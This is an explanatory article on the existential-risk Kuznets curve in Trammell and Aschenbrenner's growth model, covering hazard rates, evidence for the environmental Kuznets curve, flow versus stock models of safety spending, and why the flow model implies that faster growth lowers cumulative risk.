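# The existential-risk Kuznets curve and whether safety is a yearly expense or an accumulated stock

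## What are hazard rates, Kuznets curves, flows and stocks?

The existential-risk Kuznets curve is a hypothesis in growth economics that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe first rises as technology advances and later falls, because richer societies give up more consumption for safety. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) derived such a curve from a model of an economy that divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. The 2024 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) replaced this with a simpler trade-off, in which a planner decides at each moment how much consumption to forgo, and the risk at that moment depends on this decision and on current technology. The newest version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) keeps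 the curve as one of two ways in which technological development can lower risk.

The 2024 model assumes that safety spending reduces risk only at the time the money is spent. But much of what people mean by safety is knowledge, which takes years to gather and goes out of date. Understanding why this difference matters requires some probability, some environmental economics, and the distinction economists draw between flows and stocks.

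### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. The two combine in one formula:

probability of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

The exponential appears because the yearly chances of survival multiply. A civilization that faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each year, so its chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or roughly 90 percent. Cumulative risk over the century is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and e^(−0.1) gives the same answer, about 0.905. Cumulative risk can exceed 1 because it is a sum of yearly hazards, not a probability. At a cumulative risk of 1 the chance of survival is 37 percent, and at 2 it is 14 percent.

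The 0.1 percent is a round number used here for calculation, and nobody has measured it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it for the present day because it matches a much-cited figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics.

A small constant hazard is fatal over a long enough future. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the sum of all future hazards is finite, and a falling hazard does not guarantee that. The table shows three hazards that all start at 0.1 percent a year. The first stays there. The second, labelled "like 1/t", equals 10 percent divided by (100 + the number of years elapsed), so it halves in the first century and keeps falling towards zero. The third falls by 1 percent of its current value each year.

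| Path of the hazard | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falling like 1/t | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0 |
| Falling 1% a year | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, the probability of survival falls to zero, though very slowly, even though the hazard also falls to zero. This happens because cumulative risk grows like the logarithm of time, which increases without limit. In the bottom row, cumulative risk over the whole future adds up to 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1, the same amount that the constant hazard accumulates in its first century. When a hazard falls as 1/t^κ, there is a positive chance of lasting survival only if κ is greater than 1.

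"Survival in the limit" means that humanity never destroys itself. Humanity might still go extinct from natural causes, but in 2019 Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated that risk at below one in 870,000 a year, and both versions of the model leave it out.

Given this arithmetic, anyone who thinks that today's risk is substantial and also hopes for a long future has to believe that the present danger is temporary, a "time of perils" in the phrase that goes back to Carl Sagan. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in 2022 that people usually assert this belief without defending it. The existential-risk Kuznets curve is an attempt to defend it on economic grounds.

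### The environmental Kuznets curve

The Kuznets curve is named after Simon Kuznets, who suggested in 1955 that income inequality first rises and then falls as an economy develops. In 1991 Grossman and Krueger, studying the likely environmental effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement, found that sulphur dioxide and fine smoke in city air increased with income per head up to about $4,000 to $5,000 and decreased at higher incomes. Economists came to call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, and the World Bank's 1992 *World Development Report* popularized it.

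Researchers disagree about how well the pattern holds up. Brock and Taylor (2004), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, plotted American emissions of the main regulated air pollutants since the Second World War and found that all of them rose and then fell except nitrogen oxides, which seemed to be nearing their peak. They were more cautious about the cross-country studies. David Stern (2003), in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve*, was more critical, arguing that most of the regressions behind the curve skip basic statistical checks and that the curve disappears when those checks are applied. In his view, most emissions keep rising with income, though less than proportionally, while other changes reduce them over time in rich and poor countries alike. Estimates of the income at which sulphur emissions start to fall depend heavily on which countries are sampled, and one from a study Stern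 co-wrote exceeds $100,000 per head.

Lead emissions are the best evidence for the curve. Hilton and Levinson followed them in 48 countries from 1972 to 1992 and found that they clearly rose and then fell as income grew, but only in the data after 1983, once the damage that lead does to health had become widely known. In the earlier years, emissions rose with income throughout. Higher income seems to have reduced emissions only once people knew about the harm.

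Nobody can run such a regression on existential risk, because there is only one human history and it contains no existential catastrophe. The existential version of the curve therefore rests on theory, which descends from Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998). Brock and Taylor explain how it works. Suppose an economy could produce output F if it used its dirtiest methods. A planner picks a level of dirtiness z between 0 and 1. Actual output is F × z, and emissions are, for example, F × z² (the model allows any exponent above 1). Moving from z = 1 to z = 0.9 reduces output by 10 percent and emissions by 19 percent.

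A poor country does not give up output to reduce pollution, because its people need the output badly and the first bit of pollution does little harm. The planner therefore stays at z = 1, and pollution grows in step with the economy. As the economy grows, an extra unit of consumption becomes less valuable and an extra unit of pollution becomes more harmful. Clean-up starts at the level of income where the harm avoided by cutting a little pollution equals the value of the consumption given up to do it.

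Whether pollution falls after that point or just rises more slowly depends on the curvature of people's preferences. Curvature, written γ, is the percentage by which the value of one more unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. When γ exceeds 1, that value falls faster than consumption rises, so giving up a tenth of their consumption hurts the rich less than the poor. As a society grows richer, it will therefore trade an ever larger share of its consumption for an extra year of life.

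In Stokey's model the result is exact. Once clean-up has started and growth has settled down,

growth of emissions = (1 − γ)/ω × growth of income per head

where ω is larger the more steeply harm mounts with pollution. With ω = 2 and γ = 1.5, each 1 percent of growth lowers emissions by a quarter of a percent. With γ = 0.5 each 1 percent of growth raises them by a quarter of a percent. At γ = 1 they stand still.

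The same parameter, γ, governs the value of life, so the argument about smoke extends to extinction. Aschenbrenner measures the value of a year of life by the consumption people would give up for it, as a multiple of what they consume in a year. Suppose γ = 1.5 and consumption is scaled so that life is no better than death at a level of 1. A year of life is then worth 4 years' consumption at a level of 9, and 10 years' consumption at a level of 36. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation places the present day near the lower of these points, to match an estimate by Klenow and colleagues from US data. With γ = 0.5, the multiple never exceeds 2, however rich people become. The argument requires no special concern for distant generations, and it holds even for impatient people as long as they care about their own lives.

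Aschenbrenner points out one large difference between the two subjects. Pollution in Stokey's model reduces welfare, whereas an existential catastrophe ends it. Even so, the formula for risk in the 2024 model closely resembles Stokey's formula for pollution, with the planner's choice of how much risk to run in place of z.

Her model also fits the evidence poorly, which matters for safety. It predicts that clean-up will absorb a growing share of what the economy could produce, eventually approaching all of it. By Brock and Taylor's count, rich countries have actually spent about 1 to 2 percent of national income on pollution control, and that share has risen slowly if at all. The model also gets the timing wrong. If clean-up begins only at a threshold, emissions per dollar of output should start to fall when total emissions do. *The Green Solow Model*, a companion paper to Brock and Taylor's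 review, finds that in American data from 1950 to 2001, emissions per dollar had been falling for decades before most of the totals turned down in the early 1970s.

Brock and Taylor's preferred explanation is that clean-up methods improved. They simulate an economy that spends a fixed share of its output on clean-up, with no growing willingness to pay, while its methods improve by 5 percent a year. Pollution still rises and then falls. Stokey's model includes no such improvement, so its society becomes cleaner only by sacrificing more.

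### Flow and stock

A warehouse owner who fears burglars can pay guards by the night, but they protect the warehouse only on the nights they work. The owner can also pay someone to learn to build a better lock. This takes a while to be useful, but the knowledge remains after the payments stop. It doesn't last forever, because burglars learn too and the people who understand the lock eventually leave.

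In a flow model of existential risk, today's hazard depends on today's safety effort and not on past effort, as with hiring guards. In a stock model, it depends on safety knowledge that past effort has built up, as with building locks. The 2024 model is a flow model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe its optimal policy as "history-independent", meaning that two societies with the same technology and prospects choose the same level of safety and face the same hazard, even if one of them ignored safety for the previous fifty years.

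Economists keep the accounts of a stock with a single equation. For a stock of safety knowledge K it reads:

change in K over the year = new spending − d × K

Here d is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that stops being useful each year. This is the standard equation for machinery, which investment adds to and wear reduces. Environmental economists also use it for pollution, where emissions add to the amount in the air or water and nature removes a share each year (10 percent in Brock and Taylor's simulation). So the environmental literature already included a stock, but it was a stock of harm, and clean-up effort in Stokey's model was a flow.

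Suppose a society spends 10 units a year on safety for three years, starting from nothing, with d = 10 percent, and then stops.

| Year | Spending | Protection from guards | Knowledge lost in the year | Knowledge at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 24.4 |

The guards are at full strength in the first year and gone in the fourth. Knowledge is still growing when the spending stops, and most of it remains afterwards. If the society had kept spending 10 a year, its stock of knowledge would have levelled off at 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100, where each year's spending only replaces what is lost. Reaching nine-tenths of that level would have taken about 22 years.

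The results of such a model depend heavily on d, the share of safety knowledge lost each year. At 2 percent, half of the knowledge remains after 34 years; at 10 percent, half remains after between six and seven. At 100 percent, nothing carries over from one year to the next, and the stock K equals that year's spending. In this sense, a flow model is a stock model with d set to 100 percent, so the two differ partly in degree.

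Under this equation, a society with enough money could spend 100 in the first year and acquire the whole stock of knowledge at once. To make knowledge slow to acquire, a model has to add a limit on the yearly budget or assume that hurried research yields less for each unit spent.

Writers sometimes confuse flows with stocks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of extinction risk from advanced AI, summarizes the Kuznets-curve result by saying that humanity will put more effort into accumulating "safety goods". In Aschenbrenner's model, however, safety goods are a flow. Workers produce them at each moment, and they lower the hazard only at that moment. The technology for making them does accumulate.

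In the Kuznets-curve argument, people become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer, and their spending lowers the hazard rate. If safety is a flow, like the yearly expense of hiring guards, the hazard falls as soon as a society spends more. If safety is a stock, like accumulated knowledge of how to make locks, the hazard at that moment depends on what earlier and poorer people, who valued safety less, had already paid to learn. In the flow model, the yearly risk can turn downward, humanity can have a lasting chance of survival, and faster growth usually improves that chance. Which of these conclusions depend on treating safety as a flow rather than a stock?

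## Why would a richer society first raise and then lower existential risk?

In the flow model, a single planner decides at every moment how much of the economy's potential consumption to give up for safety. The hazard rises, peaks and then falls because the best choice changes as the economy grows.

### Technology, sacrifice and hazard

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write A for potential consumption, the most that society could consume with the technology it has. They use A as their measure of technology itself. It grows at a constant rate g, and nothing the planner does changes that rate. The planner picks x, a number between 0 and 1, and society consumes

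C = A × x

So x is the share of potential consumption that society keeps, and 1 − x is the share it gives up. The hazard rate is

hazard = h × A^α × x^β

where h is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent α is the percentage by which the hazard rises when technology advances by 1 percent and x stays where it is. The exponent β is the percentage by which the hazard falls when the planner cuts x by 1 percent.

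A government can lower x by forbidding a dangerous production method, so that society consumes less than its technology would allow. It can also lower x by paying for pandemic detection, which uses people and equipment that could have made consumer goods. Because x covers both, its real value is hard to measure. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that as of 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate of the sacrifice that matters in their model, because it leaves out the consumption that regulation prevents, and because many efforts against catastrophe are also meant to prevent smaller disasters.

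The hazard at a given date depends only on A and x at that date. This is a natural assumption for a ban, which works only while it is in force, but a strong one for research. Counting old safety research as part of A, the general state of technology, doesn't solve the problem, because A grows at the same pace whatever the planner spends, and with x unchanged a higher A means more danger.

### Why α and β must lie where they do

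Trammell and Aschenbrenner require α to be positive, so every advance in technology makes the world more dangerous if policy, x, doesn't change. Even a pessimist who thinks that technology has raised existential risk so far, and will keep raising it unless policy changes, can accept this assumption. If survival is still possible in the model, policy must be the reason.

They also require β to be greater than α. The reason is easier to see after replacing x with C/A, which gives

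hazard = h × A^(α−β) × C^β

Suppose society holds its consumption constant while technology improves, and puts the whole gain into safety. The hazard then falls only if β exceeds α. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling potential consumption halves the hazard. If β were no larger than α, society could avoid eventual catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the "destruction of civilization by other means".

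Finally, β must exceed 1, so that safety has diminishing returns. With β = 2, cutting x from 1 to 0.9 removes 19 percent of the hazard that society would face with no sacrifice, while cutting x from 0.2 to 0.1 removes only 3 percent of that same hazard.

There is only thin evidence on β. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimated in 2024 that $400 billion of well-aimed spending over a decade would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. Reducing the risk by about 5 percent for about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption implies a β of at least 87. The 1.85 percent relies on Ord's educated guesses, but the calculation uses only the proportion by which spending reduces the risk. Even if Shulman and Thornley overstated that proportion eightyfold, β would still be slightly above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set β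 to 2 in the simulation, largely to make the curve easy to see on a chart.

Requiring β to exceed α amounts to assuming that a growing economy can always buy enough protection from dangerous technology. Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. But he objects that the 2020 model ties risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the 2024 model withstands this criticism, and in one sense it does, because A now raises the hazard directly. Yet at any given level of consumption, better technology still lowers the hazard, and a society that gives up enough consumption can bring the hazard as close to zero as it likes, whatever it knows how to build. If a small group could make a pathogen from published knowledge, restraint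 by everyone else would help only as far as it paid for detection, policing and vaccines. Someone who doubts that a growing economy can always afford enough of these has a reason to reject the model that has nothing to do with wealth or preferences.

### What the planner weighs

The welfare from one year of life at consumption C is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

or log(C) when γ = 1. Here γ is the curvature of preferences, and welfare is zero at C = 1. If γ exceeds 1, welfare has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1). With γ = 1.5 the ceiling is 2. A consumption level of 9 gives 1.33 and a level of 36 gives 1.67, so most of the possible gain comes early.

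The planner discounts future welfare at a rate ρ, which can reflect impatience or natural risks that nobody can prevent. A catastrophe would destroy the value of civilization's future, v, which is the sum of all future welfare, discounted at ρ and weighted by the chance that humanity is still alive to enjoy it.

Now suppose the planner considers giving up 1 percent of consumption for a short time. The welfare lost is 1 percent of C multiplied by the value of an extra unit of consumption, which is C^(−γ). That comes to 1 percent of C^(1−γ). In return the hazard falls by β percent of its current value, and each bit of hazard avoided is worth v. If the loss is larger than the gain, the planner gives up nothing. If the gain is larger, the planner gives up more until the two are equal:

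C^(1−γ) = β × hazard × v

Most of what follows comes from this condition. To apply it, the planner needs to know current consumption, the current hazard and the value of the future, but nothing about the past.

When society is poor, the loss outweighs the gain even at x = 1, so the planner sacrifices nothing. As A grows, three things change. The hazard is larger, so a given percentage cut removes more of it. The future is worth more, because a richer society could run the same risks and consume more. And with γ above 1, a 1 percent cut in consumption costs less welfare. Since the loss keeps shrinking and the gain keeps growing, they cross exactly once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the date t*, and it arrives when

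A^(−(α+γ−1)) = h × β × v

Their simulation takes ρ = 0.02, γ = 1.5 and g = 0.02 from the middle of the range in macroeconomics, and sets α = 1 and β = 2. In year 75, which stands for the present, potential consumption is about 9 and the hazard about 0.1 percent. Giving up 1 percent of consumption for a year would lower welfare by about 3.3 thousandths of a unit. It would also cut the hazard by 2 percent of its value, which, with v at about 70, would raise welfare by 1.5 thousandths, less than half the loss. By year 100 the loss has fallen to 2.6 thousandths and the gain has risen to match it, so from then on the planner gives up some consumption for safety.

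### How fast risk falls after t*

Before t*, x stays at 1, consumption grows at g and the hazard grows at αg. After t*, if γ is above 1, v approaches a ceiling of 1/(ρ(γ − 1)) and stops growing. The planner's condition then requires the hazard to fall (γ − 1) times as fast as consumption grows. The hazard formula, written in terms of C, gives the hazard's growth rate as β times the growth rate of consumption, minus (β − α)g. Setting these two expressions for the hazard's growth rate equal gives the long-run growth rate of consumption, and the other long-run rates follow.

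| | Until t* | Long after t* (γ above 1) | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept, x | stays at 1 | falls at g × (α + γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) | level, then falls 1.2% a year |
| Consumption, C | grows at g | grows at g × (β − α)/(β + γ − 1) | grows 2%, then 0.8% a year |
| Hazard | grows at α × g | falls at g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) | grows 2%, then falls 0.4% a year |

These rates are the core of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Proposition 1, which formally states the existential-risk Kuznets curve. Consumption never stops growing, but it takes up only part of each year's progress. Society uses the rest to make life safer, and this is enough to outweigh the added danger from new technology.

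None of the three long-run rates depends on the discount rate ρ. A more impatient planner starts later and tolerates a higher hazard at each date, but the hazard falls at the same rate in the long run.

### Why survival depends on γ

The hazard after t* equals C^(1−γ)/(β × v), so the chance of lasting survival depends on how fast the welfare lost by sacrificing consumption falls relative to the value of the future.

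When γ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit, so the value of the future levels off. Meanwhile, C^(1−γ) shrinks as consumption grows, and because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard shrinks exponentially. Cumulative risk over the whole future is therefore finite, and the probability of survival is above zero.

At γ = 1, a 1 percent sacrifice of consumption lowers welfare by the same amount however rich people are. Welfare is the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by a steady amount each year, and eventually v does too. The hazard therefore falls in proportion to 1/t. This is the middle path in the earlier table of hazards, where the chance of survival still falls toward zero.

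Below 1, welfare has no ceiling. A 1 percent sacrifice costs the rich more welfare than it costs the poor, and the value of the future grows at exactly the same pace as this cost. Neither side gains on the other and the hazard settles at a constant level. With γ = 0.5 and the simulation's other numbers, that level is 0.5 percent a year. Humanity would then last about 200 years on average, growing richer the whole time. (The discount rate must also be high enough for a best policy to exist at all. Here it would have to exceed 0.5 percent.)

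Trammell and Aschenbrenner state in a corollary that the probability of survival is positive if and only if γ is greater than 1. They defend the assumption that γ exceeds 1 with estimates by Hall (1988), Lucas (1994) and Chetty (2006), which come from how people save, price risky assets and choose their hours of work. These estimates cover only incomes that people have actually had, but the corollary holds only if γ stays above 1 at incomes hundreds of times higher. Better evidence is probably not available at present, but the case for lasting survival depends on this extrapolation, whereas the case for a peak in risk does not.

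Even with γ above 1, the chance of survival can be low. If γ were 1.1 and the other numbers stayed the same, the hazard would eventually fall by only about a tenth of a percent a year. A hazard that starts at 0.1 percent a year and falls at that pace adds up to a cumulative hazard of about 1.05, which leaves a 35 percent chance of survival.

### The simulated path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest treating the simulation's first year as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Year 75 is then 2024, and the peak falls around 2050. They chose h, α and β to make the hazard about 0.1 percent today and have it start falling near year 100, partly for clarity of illustration, so the 2050 date is not a forecast. Solving the model's equations at these values gives the following path.

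| Year | Potential consumption, A | Share kept, x | Actual consumption, C | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 75 | 9 | 100% | 9 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 15 | 100% | 15 | 0.18% |
| 200 | 109 | 29% | 32 | 0.11% |
| 400 | 5,960 | 2.5% | 150 | 0.04% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the probability of survival from year 75 onwards at about 65 percent. The rise from year 75 to the peak contributes a cumulative risk of about 0.035, and the decline afterwards contributes about 0.39. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes after the peak because the hazard rate falls slowly, taking nearly 150 years to halve. A century after the peak, it is about the same as today.

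The path also requires the planner to give up 71 percent of the economy's potential consumption by year 200 and more than 97 percent by year 400. Consumption still rises throughout, but no government has ever given up most of its economy's potential consumption to prevent an event that has not happened. Stokey's model of pollution has the same feature, which fits actual clean-up spending badly.

The table also shows that, under the flow assumption, past neglect has no lasting effect on the hazard. Suppose a society ignored safety completely until year 200. It would be lucky to survive that long, and it would then face a hazard of about 1.3 percent a year, twelve times the planner's figure. If it then adopted the planner's policy, the hazard would immediately drop to 0.11 percent, and from then on it would be exactly as safe as a society that had been careful for a century.

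The model's timing depends heavily on β. If β were 87, as the estimate by Shulman and Thornley implies, and the other numbers stayed the same, a small sacrifice in year 75 would be worth about twenty times its cost. The planner would have begun making such sacrifices before 1949, and the hazard would have been falling ever since. The estimate may describe only the cheapest first measures, in which case a formula with a constant β misleads. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the exercise cannot show whether a constant β is reasonable. Or the estimate may be broadly right and actual policy far from optimal, as Shulman and Thornley argue. In that case, the rise in risk that the world has lived through would be the result of neglect, and the model gives no particular reason to expect that neglect to end when the curve is supposed to turn down.

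### Risk that rises while safety effort also rises

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge an unappealing feature of their model. On the optimal path, the hazard rises only while society sacrifices nothing for existential safety, and it starts to fall once society sacrifices anything. This is hard to reconcile with the last century, when spending on existential safety grew from essentially nothing while the hazard arguably grew too.

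The cause is a detail of the hazard function at x = 1. There, the first unit of safety spending has only a limited effect, so a poor society finds it not worth buying. The remedy is to make the first unit extremely effective. Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by an extra factor,

(1 − (1 − x)^0.6) / x

where the exponent 0.6 is their example and any value between one half and 1 will do. Under the original formula with β = 2, giving up the first 1 percent of consumption cuts the hazard by 2 percent. With the extra factor it cuts the hazard by about 7 percent, and smaller first steps are more effective still in proportion to their cost. (Economists call this a lower Inada condition on safety.) Some sacrifice is now worthwhile as soon as the future has any value. The simulated x slides down gently from the beginning, while the hazard climbs, rounds off and falls. When x is small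 the extra factor is nearly constant at 0.6, so the long-run growth rates do not change.

The repair works, but only with a suitable functional form. If the first units of safety are too effective, the hazard falls from the start and there is no Kuznets curve. If the optimal sacrifice grows too quickly at low A, there is no early period in which society sacrifices almost nothing. The rise in the curve therefore depends on how effective the first precautions are, and the fall depends on γ and on β exceeding α.

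Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove a more general version of this result for γ above 1, covering any smooth hazard function in which safety has constant or diminishing returns and the hazard responds to x at least as strongly as to A. In the distant past the planner sacrifices nothing. As long as consumption then grows without limit, the hazard goes to zero. Survival also requires the hazard to fall faster than 1/t. Since the hazard falls roughly like C^(1−γ), consumption has to outgrow t^(1/(γ−1)), which is t² for γ = 1.5. Steady exponential growth at any rate eventually exceeds this.

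Some hazard functions don't meet this condition. If α and β are both 1, for example, the hazard is proportional to consumption, and technology doesn't help make consumption safer. Under the best policy, consumption then never grows fast enough, and the probability of survival is zero.

In another variant, each unit of consumption carries a small risk, and each unit of safety equipment devoted to it is an independent safeguard that removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. The hazard then eventually falls at a rate of g × (γ − 1), which is 1 percent a year with the simulation's numbers, compared with 0.4 percent in the original. The share that society keeps still shrinks towards zero, but only in proportion to 1/t. The slow decline in the main simulation therefore comes partly from its formula, and a world in which safeguards multiply would leave the time of perils sooner.

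### The revision of 2025–2026

These equations and simulations come from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2024 text. They released a revision on 23 December 2025, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, cites a later version dated 5 January 2026.

The 2024 abstract begins with the possibility that new technologies endanger civilization, then addresses how faster progress affects the odds. The revised abstract begins the same way, but its second sentence turns to other economists, who study the trade-off between growth and risk in settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. The central result is now about the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner find is typically positive. The body of the revision states that stagnation is safe only if the current state of technology poses no risk, in a sentence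 quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter.

In the revised abstract, the Kuznets curve still comes from the wealth effect, a planner's growing willingness to pay for safety, but now also from the arrival of technological solutions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites the 2026 version, together with earlier work by the economist Charles Jones, for the claim that growth raises the value of safety relative to consumption. The paper's own model of AI development leaves this effect out. It gives each unit of AI services the same weight at every date, so growth does not make extra services matter less and does not by itself increase the willingness to pay for safety.

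The new material is about how fast technology should grow when it is already dangerous. Neither the revised abstract nor the sentences in the newsletter cover safety effort that keeps working after the spending stops.

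## Why does the flow model say faster growth is safer?

Faster growth brings dangerous technologies sooner. In the flow model it also brings forward the date when people are rich enough to pay for protection, so civilization spends fewer years exposed in between. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, a general magazine article describing an early version of the model, Aschenbrenner wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The 2024 version reaches much the same conclusion with a shorter argument.

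### Counting risk by technology level

Suppose for now that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, and that A keeps rising without limit. The usual way to find cumulative risk is to add up the hazard year by year. Adding it up level by level gives the same total:

cumulative risk = sum over all technology levels of (hazard at that level × years spent at that level)

Faster growth means civilization spends fewer years at each level of technology, so it is exposed to that level's dangers for less time. Suppose a dangerous stretch of technology carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. A civilization that takes 100 years to cross it faces a cumulative hazard of 0.2 and has an 82 percent chance of surviving. If it crosses in 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the chance of surviving is 90 percent.

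An acceleration here means reaching the same sequence of technology levels sooner. If cumulative risk is finite, any acceleration lowers it. If cumulative risk is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration can't change that, though a permanent one might make the total finite. Acceleration therefore never makes survival less likely, but people living through one could easily think it did, because the yearly hazard would climb faster than before. In a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked whether risky growth is to this extent an illusion.

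The result does not apply if society later loses its technological lead. A civilization that ran ten years ahead of its old path and then fell back to it would have faced ten years of higher hazard with no gain in safety.

By the same reasoning, going backwards is unattractive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard may well have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the spread of dangerous biology again. Repeating the century enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

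So far, there is no reason to expect the hazard to fall. If technology only makes the world more dangerous, cumulative risk is infinite however fast the economy grows. Any fall in the hazard has to come from the planner's choices.

### Why a leap in technology is a leap in time

Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, after the date t*, the condition for the best policy gives an explicit formula for x, the share of potential consumption that society keeps:

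x = (h × β × A^(α+γ−1) × v)^(−1/(β+γ−1))

Apart from constants, x depends on the current technology A and on v, the value of civilization's future. If technology grows at the same rate from a given level, the best future available from that level is the same whenever society reaches it, and so is v. Past spending on safety is not in the formula.

The planner makes the same choice at a given technology level whenever society reaches it, and the whole argument for acceleration depends on this. The hazard at each level is therefore also the same, so the risk can be summed level by level, as it was without a planner.

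Suppose technology jumps overnight from its level in year 75 of the simulation to its level in year 85, then grows at its old rate. The planner immediately starts making the choices that would otherwise have come ten years later. The hazard then follows its original path from year 85 onward, skipping the ten years in between.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out the gain. With growth of 2 percent a year, ten years of progress multiply potential consumption by e^0.2, or about 1.22. The hazard starts at 0.1 percent and would have grown by 2 percent a year, so the skipped decade would have contributed a cumulative risk of

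0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 0.011

Removing 0.011 of cumulative hazard multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, which raises it from 65 percent by about 0.7 percentage points. When the leap happens, the yearly hazard rises from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

The ten-year leap permanently raises what the world can consume by 22 percent but removes less than 3 percent of the cumulative risk ahead. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of what well-aimed spending can achieve suggests that targeted precautions reduce risk far more cheaply. The leap's effect on risk matters mainly for its sign. If the sign is right, growth that people want for other reasons does not make them less safe.

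Proposition 2 states the result in general. Write s for the speed of progress, the amount by which A rises in a year. When γ is above 1, briefly raising the speed from s to s′ at some technology level changes cumulative risk, for each unit of technology developed, by

hazard at that level × (1/s′ − 1/s)

which is negative whenever s′ is larger than s. Doubling the speed for one year, for example, removes one year's worth of hazard. The proposition adds that a longer acceleration lowers cumulative risk by at least the sum of these small changes. By the same arithmetic, if growth doubled to 4 percent from year 75 onwards, cumulative risk would fall by at least half, and the chance of survival would rise from 65 percent to about 81 percent or more.

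### A better future justifies more care today

Proposition 2 includes the words "at least" because the planner may also change policy. Expecting faster growth makes the future more valuable, so it is worth giving up more today to protect it. Under the formula for x, with the simulation's values (β = 2 and γ = 1.5), a 10 percent rise in v leads the planner to cut x by about 4 percent, which lowers the hazard by about 7 percent. Both fall as soon as the planner expects the growth, before anyone is richer.

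This effect is limited because the value of the future, v, has a ceiling when γ is above 1. In the simulation the ceiling is 100, and v is about 73 when the hazard peaks. Even the prospect of unlimited growth could therefore lower the hazard at that level of technology by no more than about 22 percent, and the effect fades as v nears its ceiling. Before t*, the planner sacrifices nothing, so a slightly better future has no immediate effect, though it brings t* forward to a lower level of technology. Most of the benefit of acceleration in this model comes from shorter exposure to the hazard.

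Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the effect of growth with that of patience, which philosophers concerned about the distant future usually want to increase. They conclude that the two effects can be of comparable size, so a temporary stagnation could do as much long-run harm as a lasting shift towards impatience. But in their simulation, long after the peak, a permanent 10 percent rise in potential consumption lowers the hazard at each later date by about 2 percent, while dividing the planner's discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7 percent. Growth would have the larger effect only if γ were above 3.

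In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove the acceleration result for the same wide class of hazard functions as their general version of the Kuznets curve, not just for the particular hazard formula. But every function in this class depends only on current technology and current policy, so the general result still relies on the flow assumption.

### Stagnation, and growth that is too slow

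If technology stops for good, the hazard stops changing, and a constant hazard makes catastrophe eventually certain. The planner could prevent this only by letting consumption fall to zero. If the simulated economy stopped growing in year 75, the planner would still give up no consumption for safety, because people would never become rich enough to want that trade. The hazard would stay at 0.11 percent a year, and civilization would last about 930 years on average.

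Stopping growth at year 75 would look like the safer choice for a long time. On the growing path, the hazard stays above its year-75 level for more than a century, and cumulative risk from year 75 stays higher than on the stagnant path for roughly 270 years. After that, the stagnant civilization has the higher cumulative risk, because its hazard stays at 0.11 percent while the growing civilization's hazard keeps shrinking. So the case against stagnation applies to people who care about survival over many centuries. Someone who cares only about survival through their grandchildren's lifetimes could accept every equation and still prefer to stop.

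Growth that continues forever can also be too slow. Suppose potential consumption grows in proportion to t^k, so that the yearly growth rate is k/t and dwindles towards zero. The hazard still falls to zero, but survival requires it to fall faster than 1/t, and this happens only if

k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

With the simulation's numbers, k must exceed 5 for long-run survival to be possible. At k = 4, potential consumption grows sixteenfold every time t doubles and people become rich without limit, but the hazard falls only like t^(−0.8), so catastrophe is still certain.

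Any steady percentage rate of growth passes this test, but the chance of survival may still be very low. If growth were 0.1 percent a year instead of 2 percent, civilization would spend twenty times as long at each technology level, and its chance of lasting survival from year 75 would be below 1 in 5,000.

If γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster growth can bring it sooner. With γ = 0.5, the growing economy lasts about another 200 years once its hazard has settled, compared with 930 for the economy that stopped growing in year 75.

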